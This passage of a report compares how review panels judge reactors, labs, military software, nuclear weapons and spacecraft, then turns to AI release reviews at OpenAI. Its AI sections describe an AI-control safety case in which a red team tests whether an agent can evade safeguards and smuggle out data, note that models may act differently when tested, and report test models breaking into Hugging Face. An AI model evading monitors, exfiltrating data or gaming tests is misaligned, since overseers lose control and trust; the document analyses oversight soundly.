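A bounding accident is useful only if nothing worse can happen. In 1966, reviewers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building, which their calculations had assumed would stay intact. According to Wellock, the Commission refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better emergency cooling, but one of its task forces accepted the industry's argument that cooling systems could be reliable enough to make a meltdown not credible. An industry association added that a major meltdown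 "would not be permitted to occur". The Commission's 1965 draft design criteria had required containment to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Better cooling does make a meltdown less likely, but the reviewers were now relying on an estimate of how much less likely, and the bounding accident was meant to make such estimates unnecessary.

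A later dispute shows how far such estimates can differ. In 1969 a consultant to the safeguards committee warned that reactors might not shut down as required after routine disturbances, such as the loss of the water supply to the steam generators. All four American manufacturers replied that such a failure was not credible, and General Electric put the odds below 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

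Replacing distance with equipment caused another problem. By the late 1970s, according to Parillo, some people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that an applicant with enough safety equipment could make almost any site pass the dose calculation. A task force recommended a return to fixed distances, but after many objections the agency decided in 1996 to keep the calculation. An applicant couldn't get round the 1950 rule by assuming a better filter, though that rule was crude and far too demanding for commercial power.

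### Containment matched to hazard class

Biologists sort experiments into classes of hazard and attach a fixed set of precautions to each, because a dose calculation is little help with a virus, which multiplies after it escapes. Most countries use four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely harm healthy adults, and requires little more than good laboratory practice. Level 2 is for organisms that cause moderate disease, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any work likely to create a spray. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, so air must flow inwards and people enter through two sets of doors. Level 4 is for organisms such as Ebola virus, which are often fatal and hard to treat. Staff at this level wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

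A reviewer first assigns the experiment to a class by asking how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether there is a treatment or vaccine. The reviewer also considers the procedure, because spinning or spraying a sample can put it into the air. The reviewer then checks the laboratory against the list of requirements for that class. Two inspectors should rarely disagree about whether a room has inward airflow, but they are much more likely to disagree about the class.

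Classification works by analogy with known organisms, so it is least reliable for new ones. In 2011, Dutch and American teams working in reinforced level 3 laboratories created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The next year, Canada's public health agency decided that such strains belonged at level 4. Neither the teams nor the agency had data on how the strains would spread among people, and nobody could ethically collect any.

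The system also depends on staff knowing what they are handling. In 2014, workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax samples to laboratories with weaker precautions because they wrongly believed they had killed the bacteria. Dozens of colleagues may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill. Equipment can also decay after an inspection. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-containment site at Pirbright in England and infected nearby cattle. Investigators thought it had probably leaked from old drains.

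In 1976, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee helped write rules for genetic engineering based on hazard classes, which the government later relaxed. For riskier experiments, the rules also required biological containment, meaning that researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. This gave some protection even if the bacteria escaped the building. AI developers have adapted hazard classes in their capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards.

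### Rigour matched to severity and control

Reviewers of software can seldom point to a physical barrier, and testing can't establish a very low failure rate. For hardware, the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Because the probability that a software function fails is so hard to determine, the standard instead ties the amount of checking for software to how much harm the software could do and how much control it has.

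A reviewer starts with the worst accident the software could contribute to. A catastrophic one could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, do irreversible and significant environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. The reviewer then decides how much control the software has over the hazard and reads a criticality index from 1 to 5 off this table:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
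|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: the software acts, and nothing else can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard or an operator has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs operators, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
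| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the work that the developer has to do:

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design, and carry out in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and carry out in-depth safety testing | Medium |
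| 4 | Carry out safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the software has no effect on safety | Not a safety matter |

A program that aims and fires a ship's gun by itself, too fast for anyone to stop it, is rated autonomous. The possible harm is rated catastrophic because the program could kill people, and the two ratings together give index 1. Adding an independent safeguard with enough time to interrupt the program doesn't change the index. To reach index 2, the engineers have to rearrange the system so that the program only requests a shot and a separate device completes the command. Independent safeguards must also cover each dangerous condition, such as a friendly aircraft in the line of fire. The developer then no longer has to analyze the code itself for safety.

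If the developer skips required work on software with index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. The summary of the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) notes that separate Defense Department instructions determine who can accept it, so the manager may not be allowed to do so alone. The nuclear weapons manual has a similar rule for lightning protection at weapon stores, where a general or admiral must approve any shortfall that could lead to a catastrophe.

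This is a sensible way to treat missing evidence, because developers who skip the checks get a bad rating until they do them, and so can't benefit from the lack of evidence. But "high" here means only that someone skipped the work, and the software may be excellent. A developer can also complete every task and still deliver a dangerous program.

The control category is the weakest part of the procedure. A developer saves a good deal of money by persuading a reviewer that an operator or backup device can step in. A person watching a screen may count as an independent safeguard, even though a tired operator with four seconds to respond may not provide much protection. The table is also a kind of risk matrix, and different reviewers may place the same system in different cells.

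AI makes the analysis harder. In a 2023 conference talk, Green noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. The Defense Department issued Change 1 in September 2023. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people in military procurement, programmes must now assess the hazards of autonomy, AI and autonomous weapons as part of the system safety process, but AcqNotes' summary gives no special method for doing so. The code analysis that index 1 requires assumes that an analyst can tell from a program's code how it will behave. The code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned, so an analyst could complete the analysis and still know almost nothing about how the system will behave.

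### As far as reasonably practicable, or no worse than before

The test in British safety law is whether the people responsible have reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliament used the phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. The European Commission later argued that it was too lenient on employers, but lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007.

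A reviewer asks the applicant to list further precautions and explain why it rejected each one. The applicant has to defend the omissions, so the reviewer doesn't need to prove that the system is dangerous. This works well when similar organisations have already adopted a precaution, because the applicant then can't easily call it impracticable.

The gross disproportion test works less well when nobody knows how likely the accident is. Suppose an accident would do £1 billion of damage and a precaution costs £1 million. If the precaution lowers the chance of the accident by 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected £1 million of damage and the company should pay for it. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is only £10,000 and the cost is 100 times greater, which most people would call grossly disproportionate. For a system with no known failure rate, both estimates of the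 reduction in risk may be defensible. The applicant also usually writes the list of precautions, and may leave out the most expensive ones.

The wording can also change over time. In 1996, the Department of Defense required nuclear weapon systems to have modern safety technology "to the maximum extent practical", consistent with cost and operational feasibility. The current manual omits "maximum", but it also no longer lists cost as a limit. The requirement may now be weaker or stronger, and a reviewer may be unable to tell which.

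Comparing a new system with an accepted one avoids the question of cost. French railways have long required a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The reviewer chooses an accepted system, lists the differences and asks whether any of them makes the new system less safe. The Department of Energy took this approach when it proposed analysing only the differences between Mars 2020 and an earlier mission.

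Judging a new system by how it differs from an old one assumes that the old system has a good record and that the list of differences is complete. The method can also fail when it is repeated, because small changes can add up until the newest system is very different from the one with the good record. American regulators clear many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may itself have been cleared in the same way. They cleared a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy this way, without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation.

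Others have compared entirely different technologies. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident and disease records to draw curves of the risk people already accepted, and concluded that nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. Wellock recounts that researchers later found the public's views depended on much more than the death rate, including whether people trusted the experts. Starr's method also required an estimate of how often reactors would have serious accidents, and nobody had one.

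### A test for a draft criterion

Before a panel adopts a criterion, it can ask whether two reviewers, working separately, could say what evidence would show that it wasn't met. One objective in the Atomic Energy Commission's 1961 draft on reactor sites would have failed this test. It said that even in an accident too severe to be credible, "the number of people killed should not be catastrophic". Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected, in *Comments on Site Criteria*, that the Commission had specified neither the accident nor the number. Without them, neither a reactor designer nor a reviewer could have shown whether a plant met the objective. The Commission left the objective out of the final rule.

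A panel can often make a vague criterion specific enough to judge. "Prevent inadvertent arming" is too loose, given what the military means by "prevent", but a panel could require at least two barriers between every outside source of energy and the detonators, and require that no single fire, impact or manufacturing defect can defeat both. A design would then fail if any route had fewer than two barriers, or if one such event or defect could defeat both. "As safe as reasonably practicable" is easier to judge if the panel makes the applicant list every precaution that a comparable organisation uses and explain each omission. For a bounding accident, the panel can specify how much of the core melts and how much escapes, as the Commission eventually did.

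A criterion can be easy to judge consistently and still be a poor guide to safety. Any two reviewers would have agreed on whether a reactor met the 1950 distance rule, but the rule required the same distance whether or not the reactor had a containment building.

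## From the evidence file to a recorded decision

Once a panel has criteria, someone has to collect the evidence, test it and write down the conclusions. The US armed forces publish a detailed procedure for doing this for nuclear weapon systems, a term that covers the weapon, the aircraft or missile that carries it, and the people and equipment around it. The review reports are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work in practice.

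### A nuclear weapon review from start to finish

The Army, Navy or Air Force convenes a Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group for each study and disbands it after accepting its report. The current Department of Defense manual calls it a Surety Group, because it also considers security and control over the weapon's use. Every group works from the same manual and has to check what became of earlier groups' findings, though these groups aren't strictly standing review panels because their members change.

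A colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equal rank normally chairs the group. The other members come from the armed services, Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and, by agreement, the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the warheads. These members are normally lieutenant colonels or the equivalent, although the older Department of Defense edition (1996) also allowed majors. No member may be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system. This rule excludes the project's own engineers, but most members still work for organisations that want the weapon to stay in service.

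Members can bring technical advisers if the chair agrees. Advisers have no formal voice, but one who spots a problem can submit a finding through the voting member from the same organisation. Under the 1996 edition, advisers could not submit findings or minority opinions at all. The change is good because an adviser may be the only person present who understands a particular component.

The current manual describes six kinds of study:

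| Study | When it takes place | What the group looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | After the design and cost study, before full-scale engineering | Safety problems that engineers can still fix cheaply |
| Preliminary | When the service decides, normally after the preliminary design review | Defects in the hardware, procedures and planned use |
| Interim | Optional, usually after significant changes to the design or planned use | Whether the system can still meet the safety standards |
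| Pre-operational | Early enough for safety rules to be in force 60 days before the system enters service | Whether the system meets the standards, and which rules it needs |
| Operational review | In the second year, then at least every five years | Whether the system still meets the standards in daily use |
| Special | After an accident, a modification or worrying new evidence | The particular problem that prompted the study |

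The 1996 edition listed a seventh, for transportation.

At least 30 days before a study starts, the service sends the members a technical description of the system, a plan for its use, a description of its safety features and the current or proposed safety rules. At the study site, the members also receive information about the warhead from the Department of Energy, the findings of earlier groups, summaries of accidents and inspections, and any existing risk analyses.

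Some of these analyses trace how a malfunction, a natural event or a human error could launch or release a weapon. Others examine how somebody could do so on purpose. Both kinds may include probabilities but don't have to. For a special study, the group also reviews any probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of component failures and human errors. The manual requires this assessment only "when available", so the group can reach a verdict without one.

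The members then hear briefings and watch crews at work, with training or inert weapons where possible. They visit a representative sample of sites, plus any very unusual ones, and check the written procedures against what they saw the crews do.

The group must decide whether the system meets the four weapon standards, fails to meet them, or cannot be verified to meet them. The third verdict is useful for a system with no known failure rate because it separates a lack of evidence from evidence of a defect. After either adverse verdict, the group must describe the events that could lead to an accident and the stage of the weapon's life when they could happen. It may still draft rules that let the system operate with a known vulnerability.

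If the members find a hazardous condition, the chair may recommend an immediate halt. The group must then state what has to change before work can resume. The warning and every minority opinion go to the service by the fastest means available. The 1996 edition required a majority to agree that the hazard existed, but the current manual omits this requirement.

Every member signs the final report, and after that nobody may change it except to correct administrative errors. The first finding states whether the system meets the standards, and each finding comes with a recommendation, even if it is "none". Members who disagree write an addendum of minority opinions. They must use the same format of findings and recommendations as the majority, and sign it. This takes more work than objecting in a meeting, but it gives the decision-makers a complete alternative they could adopt.

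The service must approve or reject each recommendation and give its reasons. If it disagrees with the group about whether the system meets the standards, it must note the disagreement in its own summary. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves or rejects draft safety rules, a decision the 1996 edition reserved for the Secretary of Defense. Officials must resolve any objections from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before they ask for approval. They only have to consider those from the Department of Energy, although its laboratories know the warhead best.

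The whole process is supposed to take 60 days from the end of the study. The group has two weeks to deliver its report, but the service is due to send the report and proposed rules to the Pentagon by the end of the same two weeks. If the group uses all of that time, the service has none left to consider the findings. Under the 1996 edition, the service had up to four months to issue its own report.

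The Under Secretary's approval depends on the system description and safety features staying substantively the same as in the package the group studied. This sensibly protects against approving one system on the evidence for another. In urgent cases, the Under Secretary can grant interim approval for up to six months. Once the rules have final approval, they stay in force until the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff rescinds them. A review is due at least every five years, but missing the date does not by itself end the permission to operate.

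### Grading findings and handling dissent

The Department of Energy separately reviews its own staff and contractors' work on nuclear explosives, such as assembling and dismantling them. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) lists "dual-Agency judgment" as one purpose of having both departments involved. In *Nuclear Explosive Safety Evaluation Processes* (2017), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the weapons, explained how reviewers should grade findings. NNSA replaced that directive with *SD 452.2B, Nuclear Explosive Safety Evaluation Processes* (2021), so some details of the 2017 procedure may have changed.

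In 2017, the reviewers worked through eight questions, such as whether a single failure could release energy inside the weapon, or whether a badly written procedure could lead a technician to make a mistake. The answers led to one of three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, standard not met | There is a gap in the protection against a nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the high explosive | For work already under way, the responsible official has 30 days to stop it, make it safe or let it continue during a further review |
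| Finding, standard met | A defect could weaken the protection if it persists, or the work falls short of the intent of another requirement | If the work breaks a requirement, correct it within a year or request an exemption |
| Deliberation topic | The group discussed a concern that did not amount to a finding | The concern goes into the report, and officials can raise its grade |

If reviewers found a credible hazard with weak or missing protection, they had to treat the protection as inadequate unless existing analyses showed that the work was safe anyway. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to do the work. The current order, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), likewise forbids work on a nuclear explosive until reviewers have evaluated it and officials have closed any finding that a standard is not met.

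Allowing a further review weakened this protection for work already under way. The official had 30 days to request the review, a senior manager had 14 days to decide whether to convene a special panel, and the panel had 30 days to report. The manager then had 14 days to pass on a decision, and the official had 14 more to act on it. Work that the original reviewers considered below standard could therefore continue for 102 days, which may be reasonable only if the reviewers were wrong.

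*Approval Process for NESS Reports* describes an older procedure that sorted findings into "pre-start" and "post-start", according to when managers needed to act. When a project is late, people may be tempted to call a finding "post-start" because fixing it first would take too long. Grading the danger separately makes this harder to hide.

The 2017 directive was also stricter than the military manual about dissent. The report had to print each minority opinion in full, and the majority had to write a reply. Where relevant, the dissenters were supposed to describe how safety could suffer if managers sided with the majority. If a vote was still tied after further discussion, the more cautious position became the majority position, and the report recorded the tie. Senior technical advisers did not vote, but their written comments on safety issues had the same status as minority opinions. According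 to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Evaluation Process* (2004), these advisers came largely from outside the department.

Under the 2004 standard, a site manager could approve a change to an operation if the reviewers agreed, but if any reviewer wrote a minority opinion, the decision went to a more senior official at headquarters. This was also a good idea, because it let a single reviewer make sure that someone under less schedule pressure looked at the problem. The drawback is that managers may press reviewers not to write minority opinions.

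Findings help only if someone acts on them. According to an earlier review published by the Department of Energy, officials did not always track findings until they were closed, even in studies that would support later approvals. By 2017, NNSA required quarterly progress reports on every open finding. Officials could close a finding because its facts were wrong, but they had to send their reasons to headquarters.

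### Claim, argument and evidence

Under the 2017 directive, reviewers were not to support a favourable conclusion with a list of every scenario they had considered. That keeps reports short, but a later reader can't tell whether the group dismissed a particular hazard or never considered it. A safety case solves this by setting out the reasoning in full, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the practice to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

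A safety case consists of a claim, evidence (test results, analyses and records), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For a bomb in a storage building, the claim might be that a fire there cannot cause a nuclear explosion. The argument is that heat will destroy the weaklink, and so disable the weapon, before it can damage the stronglink. The evidence is a series of furnace tests in which the weaklink always failed first.

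A reviewer can attack this case in three places:

- **Missing hazards.** The case considers fire alone. A burning roof beam might fall on the bomb and crush the stronglink while the weaklink still works. The military manual warns that engineers may not have tested such combinations extensively.
- **Untested assumptions.** The argument takes for granted that both parts heat up at about the same rate. A fire on one side of the bomb could leave the weaklink much cooler than the stronglink.
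- **Evidence from the wrong conditions.** The engineers tested new parts in a furnace, but the parts in the building may be 30 years old, and a fuel fire may heat them faster or slower.

Hazards missing from the file are the hardest to find because nothing in it points to them. In 2019, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, examined Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle American nuclear weapons. It found credible accident scenarios with severe consequences and "insufficient or no controls", and some of these scenarios could involve an inadvertent nuclear detonation. Pantex already had a formal safety analysis, so having a file is weak evidence that it is complete.

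Evidence from the wrong conditions is easier to prevent. NNSA's 2017 directive required demonstrations in the real workspace or a close copy, with trained technicians, representative tools and the written procedures the plant intended to use. The reviewers, not the project team, decided whether the demonstration was realistic enough. They could also recommend that members return after the work began to check that it matched the demonstration.

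Small doubts add up in a long argument. Suppose a case depends on five claims, all of which must be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If the claims aren't independent, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. A reviewer who approves every page may therefore still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Spending the time on the weakest claim often makes more sense than reading the whole file with equal care.

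### When the safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case for the fleet. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

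Haddon-Cave concluded that escaping fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The danger had existed for decades, and he thought a careful safety case would have revealed it and saved the aircraft. But BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it handed over its work, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed work it had not properly checked. The ministry's own team wanted the task finished and did not look closely enough either.

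According to Haddon-Cave, almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. But 30 years of flying provided little evidence about the risk of a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot duct, especially since the air force had modified the aircraft during that time.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and easier to understand, and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, and she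 wanted analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe. A panel can counter this tendency by asking a separate team to write the best case against approval, which would probably change more than renaming the document.

### How much carries over to AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for advanced AI models. In the simplest kind, they argue that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Goemans and colleagues (2024) worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They identify the ways a model could help an attacker and choose test tasks to represent each one. If the model fails the tasks, they infer that it couldn't help a real attacker much.

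The three objections to the bomb's safety case also apply here. The case may leave out a form of attack. It may depend on a false assumption that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones. Or the model may have been tested without the tools or patient human help that an attacker would give it. This kind of safety case also stops working once a model passes the tests, and the developer then has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

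Korbak and colleagues (2025) attempted that harder argument in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. They imagine a company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to stop the agent if it tries to smuggle out data. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, makes the model behave as badly as it can in a test. The case then needs three claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to evade the safeguards, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company has extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. Each is difficult to establish. If the model can evade the safeguards better than the red team showed, the test will understate the risk.

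Safety engineers disagree about how much of the older method these proposals preserve. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) argues that a case should build on established safety practice and cover the whole system in its setting, including its users and the ethical trade-offs. By that standard, a case about a model's abilities is at best one part of a safety case. AI researchers can reply that a general-purpose model has no single setting, because the developer doesn't know what millions of users will ask it to do.

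Both sides have a point, but AI models differ from weapons and reactors most in the evidence available. An engineer who tests a weaklink in a furnace can use physics to predict what will happen in a somewhat hotter fire. Nobody has a comparably reliable theory for predicting how a neural network will behave on inputs unlike those in the tests. Unlike a weaklink, a model may also behave differently if it detects a test. The older method is still a good way to find flaws in the argument for an AI model, but if reviewers find none, the argument deserves less confidence than it would for a weapon or a reactor.

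### Bringing Starliner back empty

In the summer of 2024, NASA had to weigh disputed evidence under time pressure. Boeing's Starliner capsule, on its first flight with a crew, had carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June for what they expected to be about a week. During the approach, five of the 28 small thrusters that steer the spacecraft stopped working, and it leaked helium, the gas that pushes propellant into the engines. Controllers restarted four of the five thrusters, and the capsule docked.

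The astronauts would need the thrusters again on the way home, to leave the station and to point the capsule for the engine burn that would bring it down. Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground in New Mexico, in a pattern that imitated the flight. They found that heat could make a small Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. But the thrusters in orbit had recovered most of their thrust, which was hard to explain if the seals were still swollen. Test firings at the station went well, but they were short and could not reproduce the whole journey home. Nobody could inspect the thrusters, because they were on the outside of a section that burns up during re-entry.

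Boeing maintained that the tests showed the capsule could bring the crew home safely. NASA's managers wanted a reliable prediction of how the thrusters would perform from undocking to the end of the burn, and nobody could provide one. Steve Stich, who ran the commercial crew programme, said afterwards that NASA would probably have chosen differently if it had had a model that could predict this. The burden of proof was therefore on those who wanted to fly, whereas before the Challenger launch in 1986 it had in effect been on the engineers who wanted to wait.

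NASA also had the option of leaving two seats empty on the next SpaceX Dragon capsule and keeping Wilmore and Williams on the station until early 2025. This had risks too, including a longer stay in space and a period in which their only way out in an emergency was on makeshift seats in another Dragon. Without a second spacecraft, the same evidence about the thrusters might reasonably have led to a different decision.

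NASA postponed the decision several times, brought in propulsion specialists from its other centres and told reporters that its engineers were divided. On 24 August, Administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return empty. It landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later, and the astronauts came home on a Dragon the following March. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because one success is very little evidence about the risk.

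NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, was critical of what had looked from the outside like a good example of how to handle dissent. The investigators found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions during and just after the flight. Some staff they interviewed felt that managers had dismissed their concerns, and arguments over how to bring the crew home had turned unprofessional. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA and Boeing had accepted explanations that did not identify the underlying cause.

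NASA then classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which it had not done at the time. The August 2024 decision still looks right given the evidence managers had. But some engineers found it hard to be heard while it was being made, and NASA might not be as lucky next time. The decision to launch a crew with poorly understood thrusters deserved at least as much scrutiny as the decision to bring them home.

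### A model decision record

A written record lets people tell later whether a panel made a reasonable decision or was only lucky. The version below combines the most useful parts of the weapon reviews with the explicit reasoning of a safety case. The right-hand column applies it to Starliner's return, but the expiry date and the events that would reopen the case are invented.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
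|---|---|---|
| Question | One decision about one version of the system and one use | Should Wilmore and Williams return in this Starliner capsule? |
| Criteria | The conditions for approval, and who has to show that they are met | Boeing must show that the thrusters will control the capsule from undocking to the end of the engine burn |
| Evidence | What the reviewers relied on, the conditions it came from and what is missing | Short firings at the station and ground tests of a similar thruster, but no reliable prediction for the journey home |
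| Findings | Each defect or doubt, its grade and the person who must respond | Nobody has proved why the thrusters lost power, so the criterion cannot be verified |
| Conditions | The decision, who made it and what must happen as a result | NASA returns the capsule empty and keeps two seats free on the next Dragon |
| Dissent | Each minority opinion in full, signed, with a reply from the majority | Boeing's argument that the capsule is safe enough for the crew, and NASA's answer |
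| Expiry date | The day on which the permission ends unless somebody renews it | Permission to undock ends on 30 September 2024 |
| Events that reopen the case | New facts that would require another review before that date | Another thruster fails, a helium leak grows or an emergency forces the crew to leave the station |

The panel should write down the question and criteria before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can easily choose a standard that the evidence already meets. "Cannot be verified" should be a possible finding, because reviewers who can only choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will have to guess when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

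The expiry date also gives the people who want to continue a strong reason to get the review done on time. Under the weapon safety rules, by contrast, permission lasts until somebody withdraws it, so work can continue while a review is late. But stopping can be unsafe, for example when a bomb is half dismantled or a crew is in orbit, so the record also needs to include what should happen to the system on the day the permission runs out.

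## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

In the United States and the European Union, a company doesn't need a licence to release a general-purpose AI model. The developer decides whether the model is safe enough. The largest developers have written their own criteria and set up internal panels to apply them. As in the weapon reviews, insiders judge their own organisation's system, but company executives make the final decision and outsiders see much less of the procedure.

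### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's main rules for preventing "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

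A review starts with automated tests. OpenAI runs them on every frontier model it plans to release, on major new agents that only its own staff will use, and on older models if a change could make them more dangerous. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. They decide in advance which score on each test would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

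The results go into a Capabilities Report. For a model that has reached a threshold, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. The framework doesn't specify which team writes these reports. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has its Preparedness team for assessing catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that it still exists.

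Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. If the group needs a final decision, its chair makes it.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts the residual risk and decides on the release. He can do this without the group's participation because, under the framework, the group explicitly has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve renewable one-year terms. It could therefore decline to reappoint a member who often objects, without giving a reason.

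The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would have the power to halt a release. That November, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted one.

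The framework doesn't name the Safety Advisory Group's members or require OpenAI to publish their votes. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its reasons for going ahead, but it may shorten or redact them. The framework has no equivalent of the signed minority opinion in a weapon review, so a reader can't tell whether the group was unanimous or badly split.

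Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI also planned a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced outside cyber defenders, who would work closely with the company's teams but only advise them.

### From a release review to a review at every stage

The 2025 framework focuses on the period just before release, although it requires safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical threshold. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

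OpenAI has since described checks that come earlier, during training. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, and it was still writing the framework for such documents.

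In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, OpenAI trains frontier models in closed environments without live internet access. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. Internal deployment can therefore be more dangerous than it sounds, so it makes sense to require approval for it.

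The Safety Advisory Group's role in these reviews is less clear. Under the 2025 framework, it assesses every release that the rules cover, but the November post says only that the determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, under the oversight of the board's committee. This could sensibly spare a small panel from routine decisions, but it could also leave the people who want to continue an experiment as the only judges of whether it is safe.

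These posts do not replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text is probably still the official one.

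In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. Its published rule is to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time, in cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI may well have chosen good safeguards, but it described them in a blog post, which no published rule requires the Safety Advisory Group to review. The group does have to review changes to the framework. An outsider now has to piece the procedure together from several documents and guess which one takes precedence.

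### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

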